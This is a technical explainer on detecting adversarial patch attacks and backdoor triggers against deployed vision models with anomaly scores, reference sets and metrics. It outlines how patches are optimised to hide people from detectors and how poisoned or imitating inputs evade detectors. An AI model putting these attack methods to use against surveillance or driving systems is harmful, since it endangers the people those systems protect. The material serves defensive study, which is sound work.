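# Detecting patch attacks on deployed vision models by scoring how unusual each input is

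## Patch attacks and what an input score can tell you

An object detector is a vision model that takes an image and returns a set of boxes, each with a label such as "person" or "car" and a number for how likely the box is to contain an object. Surveillance cameras and self-driving cars depend on such models. A deployed model produces an output for every frame, including frames unlike anything in its training data, and attackers can exploit this to make the output wrong.

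An adversarial patch is a visible, localised pattern optimised to make a vision model err, often printed and placed in the scene. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made one for a person detector that runs on camera footage. Their patch is a square about 40 cm across. When a person holds it in front of their body, facing the camera, the detector no longer draws a box around them, although anyone watching the footage can see them clearly.

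Thys and colleagues measured the effect by digitally pasting the pattern onto the people in a set of pedestrian photographs and counting how many people YOLOv2, the detector under attack, still found. They treated the model's own boxes on the original photographs as the truth, so its detection rate without the patch was 100% by definition. The rate fell to 26% with the patch, but only to 87% with a square of random noise in the same place, so most of the loss comes from the particular pattern rather than from covering part of the body.

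They showed the printed version on video but did not count how often it worked. It had to sit near the middle of the body, where they had placed it during optimisation, and it worked poorly on detectors with a different architecture. The effect of newer patches still depends on distance. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that printed 24 cm squares hide people best at 1 to 1.5 metres. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 patches and found that the victim model's average precision, a standard accuracy measure, recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to 9 metres.

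### How an attacker makes a patch

The attacker needs a copy of the target model, or of a similar one, and a set of photographs. In Thys and colleagues' procedure, the patch starts as a square of random colours. The attacker pastes it onto every person in a batch of photographs and runs the model to get the score it assigns to each person. Because the model is differentiable, the attacker can work backwards from that score to compute which small colour change to each pixel of the patch would lower it. The attacker makes those changes to the patch, leaving the model unchanged, and repeats the process with another batch.

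A pattern tuned to one photograph would fail as soon as the person turned or the light changed. So each time the program pastes the patch, it first rotates it by up to 20 degrees, rescales it, shifts its brightness and contrast, and adds noise. The optimisation lowers the average score over all the people and all these changes, which favours patterns that also work on people and viewpoints outside the training photographs. Two penalties keep the colours printable and the transitions between them smooth enough for a camera to pick up. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced the same method for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. It chooses the patch that maximises the probability of the attacker's label, averaged over many images, positions, sizes and rotations. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*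 (2025) replaces cardboard patches with cloth printed in a pattern that repeats like wallpaper, so that a tailor can make whole garments from it.

This basic recipe includes no reward for looking normal, so there is reason to hope that a measure of unusualness will detect patches. An attacker can add such a reward, though this involves a tradeoff, to produce a naturalistic patch, which is constrained to look like an ordinary picture, such as a dog or a cartoon.

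In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of patch attack. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there, while an appearing attack makes it report an object of the attacker's choice where there is only the pattern. For the appearing attack, they nested one pattern inside another, one for long range and one for short. Across both kinds of attack, they reported success rates of up to 92.4% at distances from 1 to 25 metres, so the weakening with distance that Zheng and colleagues measured depends a good deal on the patch's design.

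A patch can hide an object without touching it. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a paper on provable defences, treats patches over the object, near it and far from it as separate threats, because earlier attacks had succeeded from a distance. How much a hidden person matters depends on the rest of the system. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, point out that a person missing from one frame may matter little if the tracking software recovers the identity in later frames, while an appearing attack can flood operators with ghost detections.

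A backdoor trigger looks similar to an adversarial patch but works differently. It is a pattern that the model learned to respond to during training, often because someone tampered with the data, and that the attacker later shows to the finished model. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, distinguish the two by timing, since attackers implant backdoors during training and carry out adversarial attacks when the model is in use. The timing affects how the pattern looks. An adversarial patch has to exploit weaknesses that a normally trained model happens to have, which usually produces something garish, whereas a trigger can be a plain yellow sticker because the model has learned to respond to it.

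### Why the model's own confidence is no safeguard

Most classifiers convert their raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1 (the "softmax" step) and report the largest as their confidence in the answer. It seems natural to distrust answers with low confidence and accept the rest.

Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed patch next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The higher confidence is unsurprising, since they had optimised the patch to increase the probability of "toaster". Networks can also give high confidence to images that don't show a real scene. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images that look like white noise to people but that networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence.

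Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured the problem over many images. Their attacks altered every pixel very slightly instead of adding a patch, so the figures apply to patches only by analogy. If low confidence is a useful warning sign, confidence should usually be higher for a randomly chosen clean image than for a randomly chosen attacked one. At the smallest alteration they highlight, it was higher only 37% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance.

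An attack can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer, as in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026). A successful hiding attack leaves no detection box, so there is no confidence to check.

The remedy is to judge the input separately from the answer. An anomaly score measures how much an input differs from a set of reference images that the operator presumes to be clean. The operator picks a threshold, and any input that scores above it raises an alarm. There are many formulas for the score. Some use the vision model's internal numbers, and none require examples of attacks.

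### Three questions that come apart

An alarm of this kind means that an input is far from the reference images, but people tend to take it to mean more. Whether the input is unusual, whether the model's prediction is wrong, and whether someone is attacking are separate questions, and the answer to any one can be yes when the other two are no.

An input can be unusual without being an attack. If a man in a carnival costume with a huge papier-mâché head crosses the car park, a decent anomaly score will be high, even though the person detector correctly puts a box around him. Thys and colleagues measured a similar case using squares of random noise. Few people have a square of noise on their chest, but the detector still found 87% of those who did. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it comes from a different source or population than the training data, whether or not an attacker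 is involved. Images taken through snow on the lens or with a new camera model both qualify.

A model can be wrong about an ordinary image. For example, a detector might miss a woman in a dark coat standing half behind a parked van at dusk. If the camera records a hundred such frames a week, the anomaly score should not be expected to be high, and a low score should not count as a failure of the score. Yuan and Zhang (2026) accounted for ordinary errors when they measured patches in *AdvScene*, because models sometimes failed from difficult viewpoints with no patch in the scene. For attacks that only suppress the right answer, they subtracted the failure rate without the patch from the failure rate with it.

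Lastly, an attack can be under way without succeeding. Yuan and Zhang stuck printed patches on seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took roughly 300 photographs of each. The patches produced the attacker's chosen label in 45% of the photographs, but in only 0.2% of those taken from closer than a metre and at an angle of 45 degrees or more. These figures count only the attacker's chosen label, so the model may have made other mistakes in the remaining photographs. A security guard would still want to know that someone was attempting an attack. The score for such a frame depends on how much of the picture the patch fills and how odd it looks, so a naturalistic patch seen from far away may barely raise it.

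A single score can also do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Kalita and Singh tested a score that checks whether the label stays the same after small changes to the image, such as a slight blur. On clean images, softmax confidence, a simpler score, was better at picking out the model's mistakes in every family of models they tried. On attacked images, confidence did worse than the other score and worse than chance.

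Whether an input counts as unusual depends on the measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a score built on a classifier's internal features measures only whether those features are atypical. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns features that distinguish the two. Given an image of an airplane, it may produce features typical of dogs, and the score will then be low even though the object is clearly not a dog. The paper's argument is about natural images, but an attacker who can steer a model's outputs may be able to steer its features as well.

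### Counting alarms

Testers evaluate an attack detector by running it on images they already know to be attacked or clean. In an invented example, they have 100 attacked images and 1,000 clean ones, and they try three thresholds on a score that runs from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Attacked images that raise an alarm (of 100) | Clean images that raise an alarm (of 1,000) | Detection rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
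|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 40% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 50 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 200 | 95% | 5% | 20% |

The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacked images that raise an alarm, and the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of clean images that raise an alarm. An image counts as attacked here if it contains the patch, whether or not the patch fooled the model. A tester who counts only successful attacks will get a different detection rate from the same detector.

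Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean images. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots this tradeoff, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, the detection rate on the vertical axis, and one point for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Joining the three points of the table and the two corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of about 0.94. The attacked image therefore scores higher in about 94,000 of the 100,000 possible pairs of one attacked and one clean image.

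The 37% from Kalita and Singh is an AUROC of 0.37. They score confidence rather than anomaly, so a good detector would rank clean images higher. Li and colleagues report a result close to chance. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A common feature-based distance gave an AUROC of 0.537 because the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'.

The detector has an AUROC of 0.94, but at the strictest threshold in the table it misses 40 attacks in 100. AUROC averages over thresholds that include ones no operator would choose. It also does not account for how common attacks are. In the example, one image in eleven is an attack, far more than any real camera is likely to capture. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes the area under the precision-recall curve as particularly informative for rare inputs, since precision is the share of alarms that are genuine.

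The same problems arose earlier in network intrusion detection. Signature-based detection looks for traces of known attacks, so it misses new ones. Anomaly-based detection builds a profile of normal activity and flags whatever departs from it, which in principle covers attacks that nobody has catalogued. In practice it has been known for high false-alarm rates, because legitimate users also do new things, such as running a backup at three in the morning or installing new software. It also misses intruders whose traffic fits the profile.

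An attacker with a physical patch must make its pattern overpower the rest of the scene through a lens, at whatever angle the camera has, a constraint that a network intruder may not face. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, found that most efforts to make patches less conspicuous had also weakened them, though they cite work that claims to have improved both concealment and effectiveness. If the trade-off holds, effective patches will tend to look odd to people. But a detector can only measure an input's distance from the images that somebody chose as normal, which may not match what a person would notice.

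## Choosing the images that define normal

If an operator builds the reference set for a car-park camera from July footage, the anomaly score will be high in January for snow on the ground, headlights at four in the afternoon and people in bulky coats. The formula is working correctly, but its scores depend on the reference images, so whoever picks them decides what counts as unusual.

The reference images can come from the camera, the vision model's training data or, as in a detector called AutoDetect, a general photo collection. A narrow set produces false alarms whenever something ordinary changes, while a broad set produces fewer but gives an attacker more ways to avoid detection. If the reference images include many people in printed T-shirts, for example, a naturalistic patch showing a dog may not score as unusual.

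### Ranking images from typical to exceptional

50,000 candidate images are too many for anyone to inspect closely, so a way of sorting them helps. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a consistency score for labelled images in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*. The score is high when a model trained on similar images, but not on the image itself, labels it correctly. An ordinary chair scores high because the dataset contains many similar chairs. Their example of an exception is the Iron Throne, a chair that has little in common with the rest.

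To define the score for an image x with label y, draw a training set D of n random examples from the data distribution, leave out x itself, train a model on D, and check whether it labels x as y. The expected accuracy over many such draws is

C(x, y; n) = average over D of Pr[the model trained on D without (x, y) labels x as y].

This number is high for a typical image even when n is small, and stays low for an exceptional one even when n is large. Averaging it over the values of n gives the consistency score, which lies between 0 and 1. Unlike with an anomaly score, a high value means the image is regular.

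Computing this directly is impractical. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, Jiang and colleagues calculated that a reasonably accurate estimate would take more than two trillion models. They reduced this number in two ways. Accuracy changes little between similar values of n, so they tried only nine sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data. They also tested each model on every image left out of its training subset, instead of training a new model for each image. With 2,000 models per size, they needed 18,000 in total. For the much larger ImageNet, they had enough compute for only one size, and trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets.

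The top-ranked images were close-up, centred shots of standard-looking objects. The bottom-ranked images included some that were apparently mislabelled, some in which the object was barely visible, and correctly labelled oddities such as a burning forest and a bottle lying on its side. For some of these, accuracy was below chance even when the models trained on 90% of the data. More data can make an ambiguous image harder to classify, because the model learns more strongly the general pattern that the image breaks.

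Jiang and colleagues also looked for substitutes for the consistency score that need only one training run. The best was learning speed, which they measured as the probability the model gave to the correct label, averaged from the start of training onwards. Images that the model learned early tended to have high consistency scores, and the rank correlation peaked at about 0.9. When they replaced the labels of a random quarter of CIFAR-10, the quarter of images with the lowest learning speed contained over 95% of the relabeled images.

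None of these methods can score a frame as it arrives from a camera. The full score requires training thousands of models, the learning-speed version works only for images in the training set, and both need the correct label. Using the model's own answer as the label would assume that the answer is right, but an attack may have made it wrong.

### Rare images that belong

The ranking is more useful before deployment, for finding legitimate images that a detector may later flag. Jiang and colleagues found such images in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. Removing the lowest-ranked training images at first made the resulting model more accurate, because most of those images were mislabeled. After roughly 10,000 removals, accuracy fell because the removals had reached images that were rare but correctly labeled.

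An operator can make the same mistake by deleting strange-looking images to clean up a reference set. The deleted images no longer count as normal, but the things they show still appear in front of the camera.

A low overall false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate on one kind of image. Say a supermarket camera records 10,000 clean frames a week, and 50 of them show a delivery lorry with an enormous strawberry printed on its side. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% raises about 100 alarms on these 10,000 frames, and all 50 lorry frames may be among them. The false-alarm rate for the lorry frames would then be 100%, even though the overall rate is still 1%. Worse, the guards will learn to dismiss alarms about large printed pictures, so they may also dismiss an alarm about an attacker's patch, which is itself a printed picture.

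The consistency ranking gives the operator a short list to check by hand. The operator should correct or remove mislabelled images and keep the rare but correctly labelled ones. They should then run the detector on the rare images, since a low consistency score doesn't guarantee a high anomaly score. Jiang and colleagues tested measures of how crowded an image's neighbourhood is that, like many anomaly scores, don't use labels. On raw pixels, these measures had rank correlations with the consistency score of only about −0.10 to 0.15. On a network's learned features, the simplest label-free measure did worst of the four they compared.

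If the detector does flag the lorries, the operator can add more lorry frames to the reference set. This should reduce the false alarms, but it also makes large printed pictures in general score as less unusual, so the detector may miss more patches. Whether this is worth doing depends on how often lorries come and how much harm a missed patch would do.

### When the reference images contain triggers

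The unusual images discussed so far had not been tampered with. If an attacker has tampered with the training data, the harmful images may be among those ranked most regular.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, put backdoor triggers into 10% of CIFAR-10 using nine different attacks and trained a network on each poisoned dataset. Every network's error fell much faster on the triggered images than on the clean ones, and for six of the nine attacks it was almost zero on the triggered images after two passes through the data. The trigger acts as a shortcut because it is much easier to learn that a checkered square always goes with the label "truck" than to learn to recognise a truck.

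A ranking by learning speed would therefore tend to place triggered images among the most regular. The full consistency score should have the same problem, because a model trained on some of the triggered images will predict the attacker's label for the ones left out. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defences, also found that models learned triggered images faster in most cases, but not always for BadNets, an early attack that stamps a small fixed pattern on the images.

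The images that score as most typical can be the poisoned ones. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to pick 100 clean images per class from poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 by taking those with the lowest outlier scores. One method measured each image's distance from a typical picture of its class, reconstructed from a network trained on the poisoned data. Under an attack called Narcissus, all 100 images it picked for the attacker's class were poisoned, whereas picking at random would have given about 90 clean ones. The reconstructed picture presumably contained the trigger. Another method, based on the directions in which the network's features vary most, picked 94 clean images out of 100, so the failure depends on the score as well as the data.

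Even a little contamination in the clean images can weaken a detector. Zeng and colleagues tested one that learns from 100 clean images and looks for traces of triggers in an image's frequency spectrum. It caught 99.95% of poisoned images, but only 3.11% when they replaced one of the 100 clean images with a poisoned one. Few defences are likely to be this fragile, and others in the same comparison lost less from larger amounts of poison, but the result is a good reason to check that supposedly clean images are clean.

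Attacked images in the reference set mainly cause a detector to miss other attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies methods that judge a new input by where its score ranks among the scores of reference examples. Outliers among those examples tend to make the methods too cautious, so they miss more outliers without raising more false alarms. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that 5 of 100 supposedly clean images exceed it. If three of those five are attacked images, only two of the 97 clean ones exceed it. The threshold is then too high, and the operator may not notice the missed attacks by watching only the alarms, because the detector raises fewer false alarms than intended.

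Deleting every reference image that the detector flags would also wrongly remove the strawberry lorries. The same paper instead has a person check a small number of the most suspicious reference images, such as 50, and removes only the confirmed outliers.

People can also miss poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues gave 48 professional annotators sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned. When the attack changed both the images and their labels, the annotators missed about 11% of the poisoned images. When it changed only the images, they missed over 86%, close to the rate expected from guessing. The images were tiny, and many of the changes were faint. A garish printed square in a full-size photograph should be much easier to spot, but a plain yellow sticker may not be, because an inspector has no reason to suspect it.

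Software can help separate clean images from poisoned ones. Zeng and colleagues' method searches for a split of the dataset in which a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, on the theory that models learn different things from clean and poisoned images. In their tests, it picked out entirely clean subsets under a wide range of attacks. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) reports that defences needing clean data can work with a subset filtered from poisoned data. It counted 25 successes with a subset filtered from a tenth of the poisoned training set, and 23 with a separate clean sample equal to 5% of the training data.

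Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, question whether a reference set should be large and contain only clean images. Checking images one by one takes a lot of work, and it will turn up some poisoned examples, which most defences throw away. A clean set shows only what clean data look like, so a detector built on it must treat any departure from them as suspect. Confirmed poisoned examples also show where the attack lies. SAGE compares each training image with a small set of both kinds and gives the most weight to the most similar ones. Against three attacks that use no trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every CIFAR-10 test while discarding less than 2% of the training data.

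Clean images alone can only help identify unusual inputs, and some of the evidence about which inputs are attacks has to come from attacks. But Han and colleagues' method cleans training data and does not screen incoming frames, and an operator who has not yet seen a patch attack has no confirmed examples to use. One of their findings carries over more easily. The spread of clean examples across classes mattered more than their number, which suggests that for a camera, a few frames from every season and hour may be more useful than another thousand from July.

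### Training data or trusted images

The model's own training set is the convenient choice of reference set because it is large, already available, and covers what the model has learned to handle. But if the reference set includes images containing a backdoor trigger, the detector may miss that trigger. Adversarial patches are less often a concern, but they can still get into a reference set if someone is carrying one while the operator records footage.

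Training data are also a poor guide to how new clean inputs will score, even when nobody has tampered with the training data. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 10%. The actual rate averaged 19.4% with thresholds from training data and 10.0% with thresholds from separate clean test data. The features of the new inputs differed from those of the training inputs mainly in their spread, so shifting the average did not help.

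Separate trusted images avoid much of this if they come from the camera in use. However, a set of a few hundred frames will miss many rare but legitimate sights, and someone has to vouch for each frame. A sensible compromise is to build the score from a broad collection, perhaps including the training set, and calibrate the threshold on separate trusted frames from the camera. If the training data come from an unknown source, it is safer to use trusted images for both the score and the threshold and accept more false alarms.

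A model can contain a backdoor even when the images used to define normal are trusted. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes a backdoor built into a network's structure that still worked 96.2% of the time after complete retraining on clean data.

Some detectors can score an input without reference images. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, to each incoming image and increases the severity until the model's label changes. In a model with a backdoor, clean images tend to change label at similar severities across the kinds of corruption, while triggered images keep their label under some kinds and lose it quickly under others. The score is the standard deviation of those severities. Five of the six earlier detectors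 that Liu and colleagues list need clean data. Theirs can compute the score without it, but an operator still needs clean images to know what false-alarm rate a given threshold will produce. Liu and colleagues attribute the effect to the way attackers train backdoors into models, so there is no particular reason to expect it from an adversarial patch on a normally trained model.

### Letting the reference set update itself

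Any set of normal images the operator chooses will go out of date, for example when a supermarket repaints its trolleys or the camera gets a new lens. Letting the detector keep learning from frames it scores as normal is appealing but risky.

Balachandran tested detectors that do this. The experiments involved no patches and used 96 combinations of datasets and encoders, networks that turn an image, a text or a document into a list of numbers. Inputs arrived in batches, and outliers made up 1% to 50% of the stream, either scattered or in bursts. One type of detector stores inputs it has classed as outliers and gives higher scores to new inputs that resemble them. After each batch, it adds a fixed share of the inputs to the store, choosing those that look most like outliers.

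When a batch contains no outliers, the detector still adds its fixed share of inputs to the "outlier" store, so the most unusual clean inputs go in. Other clean inputs that resemble them then get higher scores, and the detector adds some of those too. When outliers were at most 10% of the stream and came in bursts, clean inputs eventually made up more than 90% of the store. AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than for the same detector without updating.

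Let ρ be the share of the store that is there by mistake. Balachandran found that the share of mistakes among new additions was very nearly a + bρ, where b measures how much old mistakes lead to new ones. The share ρ stops changing when new additions contain the same share of mistakes as the store, so a + bρ = ρ and therefore ρ = a/(1 − b). For all the data together, a = 0.048 and b = 0.947, so ρ settles at about 0.91.

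When outliers made up 1% of the stream, the lowest rate tested, mistakes already in the store had little effect on new ones, although the term "self-poisoning" suggests they are the main problem. At that rate, a was 0.94 and b only 0.03, so nearly all the additions were mistakes whatever the store already held, because the rule had to add a fixed share of every batch. Attacks on a real camera are likely to be rarer still, so any rule that must add something after every batch is a bad idea.

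A reference set expanded with the most normal-looking frames is closer to the detectors considered here. Balachandran also tested that version, which lost only 0.026 in AUROC under the same conditions. But the outliers in those streams were not designed to look normal. There was also little to gain from the risk, since adding thousands of truly clean inputs changed AUROC by less than 0.005.

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, controls which examples enter the outlier store. It compares each candidate only with a fixed reserve of clean examples and admits it if it is more extreme than almost all of them. In the main tests, wrongly admitted examples never made up more than 11.1% of the store, and the false-alarm rate averaged 5.6%, against a target of 10%. But WARDEN's median detection rate was 11 percentage points lower than that of the fixed score alone at the full 10% allowance, because WARDEN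 set aside half its allowance for the store, which detected almost no additional attacks.

Any update without labels also has a limit. If scores at the car park creep upwards, normal scenes may have changed, or 5% of the frames may now come from an attacker whose images score like the oddest tenth of normal ones. Balachandran proves that these two situations can produce the same stream of scores. A rule that keeps false alarms to 10% in the first case can therefore catch at most 69% of the attacker's images in the second. A person can tell the cases apart by looking at some of the frames, so it makes sense to have someone check new reference images before they are added.

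Balachandran also tested WARDEN against outliers that imitate clean data. In 12 of the settings, Balachandran moved each outlier part of the way towards the nearest clean example in the reserve.

| Distance moved towards the clean example | Detection rate | Mean false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.5% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 21.6% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 4.5% |

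The test changed the encoders' numbers directly. An attacker with a printed patch controls only part of the picture, and the change has to survive being captured by a camera, so these rates are not estimates for patch attacks.

A guarantee on false alarms covers only clean inputs, so a detector that never raised an alarm would meet it. WARDEN kept its average false-alarm rate below the target at every step while its detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. By the end, clean inputs were about eleven times as likely as outliers to raise an alarm.

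## Scoring the whole image

With the reference images chosen, the operator needs a formula that turns each new frame into one anomaly score. Researchers developed most of the common formulas for image classifiers. A classifier's earlier layers turn the pixels of an image x into several hundred or a few thousand numbers, the features f(x). The last layer combines the features into one number per class, the logits z₁ to z_K, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The formulas differ mainly in whether they use the probabilities, the logits, the features, or numbers from many layers at once.

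### Scores from the model's outputs

The simplest anomaly score is one minus the largest probability:

S(x) = 1 − max over k of p_k(x), where p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Scoring an image by its top softmax probability needs no stored data and almost no extra computation, since the model already computes the probabilities. But softmax loses information, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of (10, 2) and (5, −3) both give a top probability of 0.9997, although the first image produced larger logits for both classes.

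The energy score keeps that information. For a temperature T, which is often 1, it is

E(x) = −T log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)).

When one logit is much larger than the rest and T is 1, the energy is close to minus that logit, so the two images above have energies of about −10 and −5. A higher energy means less evidence for any class, so the image counts as more unusual. The energy score takes about as much computation as the softmax score.

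The overall level of the logits often drops for strange images, even though the usual training procedure rewards a network only for its probabilities and so doesn't require this. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) used four classifiers trained on the photo collection ImageNet to test how well different scores separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from five other collections, including pictures of wildlife and of textures. Energy separated them better than softmax on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and RegNet, but worse on two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T.

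Some classes also receive larger logits than others regardless of what the image shows. Gursoy and Mansard tried subtracting each class's average logit before computing the energy. On its own, this correction barely changed the average AUROC on the unfamiliar collections, which was 0.813 with it and 0.818 without it.

### Distance to the nearest class

The features of clean images from one class form a cloud of points. A natural measure of unusualness is how far a new image lies from the nearest cloud, relative to the cloud's spread. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this idea to trained classifiers using the Mahalanobis distance. Their method averages the features of the N_c reference images in each class c to get a mean μ_c. It then computes one covariance matrix for all N reference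 images, which records how much each feature varies around its class mean and which features vary together:

Σ = (1/N) × the sum over all reference images of (f(x) − μ_c)(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ.

The squared distance of a new image from the nearest class is

D²(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean images vary little. Lee and colleagues use −D² as a confidence score, so D² is an anomaly score.

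Lee and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. Under that assumption, the class probabilities have exactly the form that softmax produces. Other distributions lead to the same probabilities, so a softmax classifier's features aren't necessarily Gaussian, and they also tested the idea by experiment. When they gave each test image the label of the nearest class mean, accuracy was about the same as with softmax.

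They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the softmax score caught 32% of the house numbers and D² caught 55%. Two additions raised the D² figure to 96%. One slightly changes each image's pixels before scoring to bring its features closer to the nearest class mean, which in practice separates familiar and unfamiliar images further. The other computes a distance at many layers and takes a weighted sum of the results.

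Lee and colleagues chose the weights by fitting a regression that separates normal from abnormal validation examples, so the combined score needs example anomalies, which an operator may not have. Lee and colleagues reported that weights fitted to one simple attack also worked against three more complex ones, but performance can depend heavily on the choice of examples. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) used the method to recognise photographs of places as unfamiliar to a ViT-B/16 trained on CIFAR-100. AUROC was 0.99 when the example anomalies were also photographs of places, but 0.03 when they were house numbers. At 0.03, the score almost always ranked a photograph of a place as more normal than a clean image. A one-layer version that needs no example anomalies reached 0.97. On VGG16, an older network,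 AUROC was 0.99 with either set of examples.

### An example with two classes

A classifier with two features shows how these scores can disagree. Say class A has mean (0, 0) and class B has mean (4, 0). Both classes have the covariance matrix diag(1, 0.25), so the features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5.

If the two classes are Gaussian and equally common, the best classifier is linear. Its logit gap, the logit of B minus the logit of A, is half the difference between the squared distances to the two means:

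gap = ½(D²_A − D²_B) = ½(f₁² − (f₁ − 4)²) = 4f₁ − 8.

The second feature cancels out. If we set the logit of A to 0, the logit of B equals the gap, and the scores at four points are as follows.

| Point | Logit gap | Softmax confidence | Energy (T = 1) | D² to nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), the mean of B | 8 | 0.9997 | −8.0 | 0 |
| (2, 0), halfway between the means | 0 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 4 |
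| (4, 2) | 8 | 0.9997 | −8.0 | 16 |
| (8, 0) | 24 | almost 1 | −24.0 | 16 |

The point (8, 0) is four standard deviations from the mean of B, on the side away from A. Its softmax confidence falls short of 1 by only 4 parts in 100 billion, because the point is far from the boundary between the classes. Its energy is −24, which makes it look more normal than the mean of B. The Mahalanobis score does flag it, because its squared distance from the mean is 16. In two dimensions, a fraction exp(−t/2) of a Gaussian class lies at a squared distance greater than t, so only 1% of the class's members are beyond 9.21 and about 1 in 3,000 are beyond 16.

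The outputs also cannot distinguish (4, 2) from the mean of B, because the classifier does not use the second feature. The halfway point shows the opposite disagreement. Its label is doubtful, with softmax confidence as low as it can be for two classes, but the point is not unusual, since 14% of each class's members lie at least as far from their mean.

Energy fails at (8, 0) because the logits in the table leave out −½fᵀΣ⁻¹f, a term that is the same for both classes. Adding it would make the logits −½D²_A and −½D²_B. The probabilities would stay exactly the same, but the energy would be 8 at (8, 0) and about 0 at the mean of B, so (8, 0) would correctly score as more unusual. Softmax training doesn't favor learning a term that doesn't affect the probabilities, and a linear last layer couldn't produce this one anyway, because it contains squares of the features.

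### Distance to the nearest reference images

In practice, the features of a class may not form a single cluster. A car-park camera might produce one cluster by day and another by night, and their common mean could lie between the two, where there are hardly any clean frames. An unusual frame there would get a low D².

The nearest-neighbour score avoids the problem by keeping the features of every reference image. It measures the distance to the k-th closest one:

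S(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x₍ₖ₎)‖, where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference image.

This score needs no class labels, which is convenient for camera footage. With k = 1, a single attacked frame in the reference set can make similar attacked frames look normal. With k = 50, one stray frame has little effect, but if a strawberry lorry appears in only 20 reference frames, new frames showing it will keep raising alarms because their fiftieth-nearest neighbours don't show the lorry.

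Storing the features of all 1.28 million ImageNet training images takes 3.9 to 15.5 gigabytes, depending on the network, according to Gursoy and Mansard. The Mahalanobis score needs only about 1.4 million numbers, or roughly 5 megabytes, for a network with 768 features and 1,000 classes. Searching the stored features is also slow, although a reference set of a few thousand frames from one camera would need much less storage and be much faster to search.

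### Comparing the layers with the answer

Capelli and colleagues designed MACS (Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring), a score that uses many layers but needs no example anomalies. It checks whether the network's intermediate layers agree with its final answer in the way they usually do for that answer.

Working with the raw numbers from every layer would take too much computation, so MACS first shortens them. A typical layer multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the directions in the input that have the most influence on the layer's output. MACS keeps the first κ of these directions as the columns of a matrix Q and computes

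v = Qᵀ[h; 1],

where the 1 takes care of the added constant. A long list of numbers h becomes a short list v.

Next, MACS groups the short lists from the training images into overlapping Gaussian clusters. For a new image it calculates the degree of membership m_i in each cluster i, with the memberships adding up to 1. From the training labels it also knows U_li, the share of images in cluster i that have label l. Multiplying and adding gives an estimate of the label from this layer alone:

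g_l = the sum over i of U_li × m_i.

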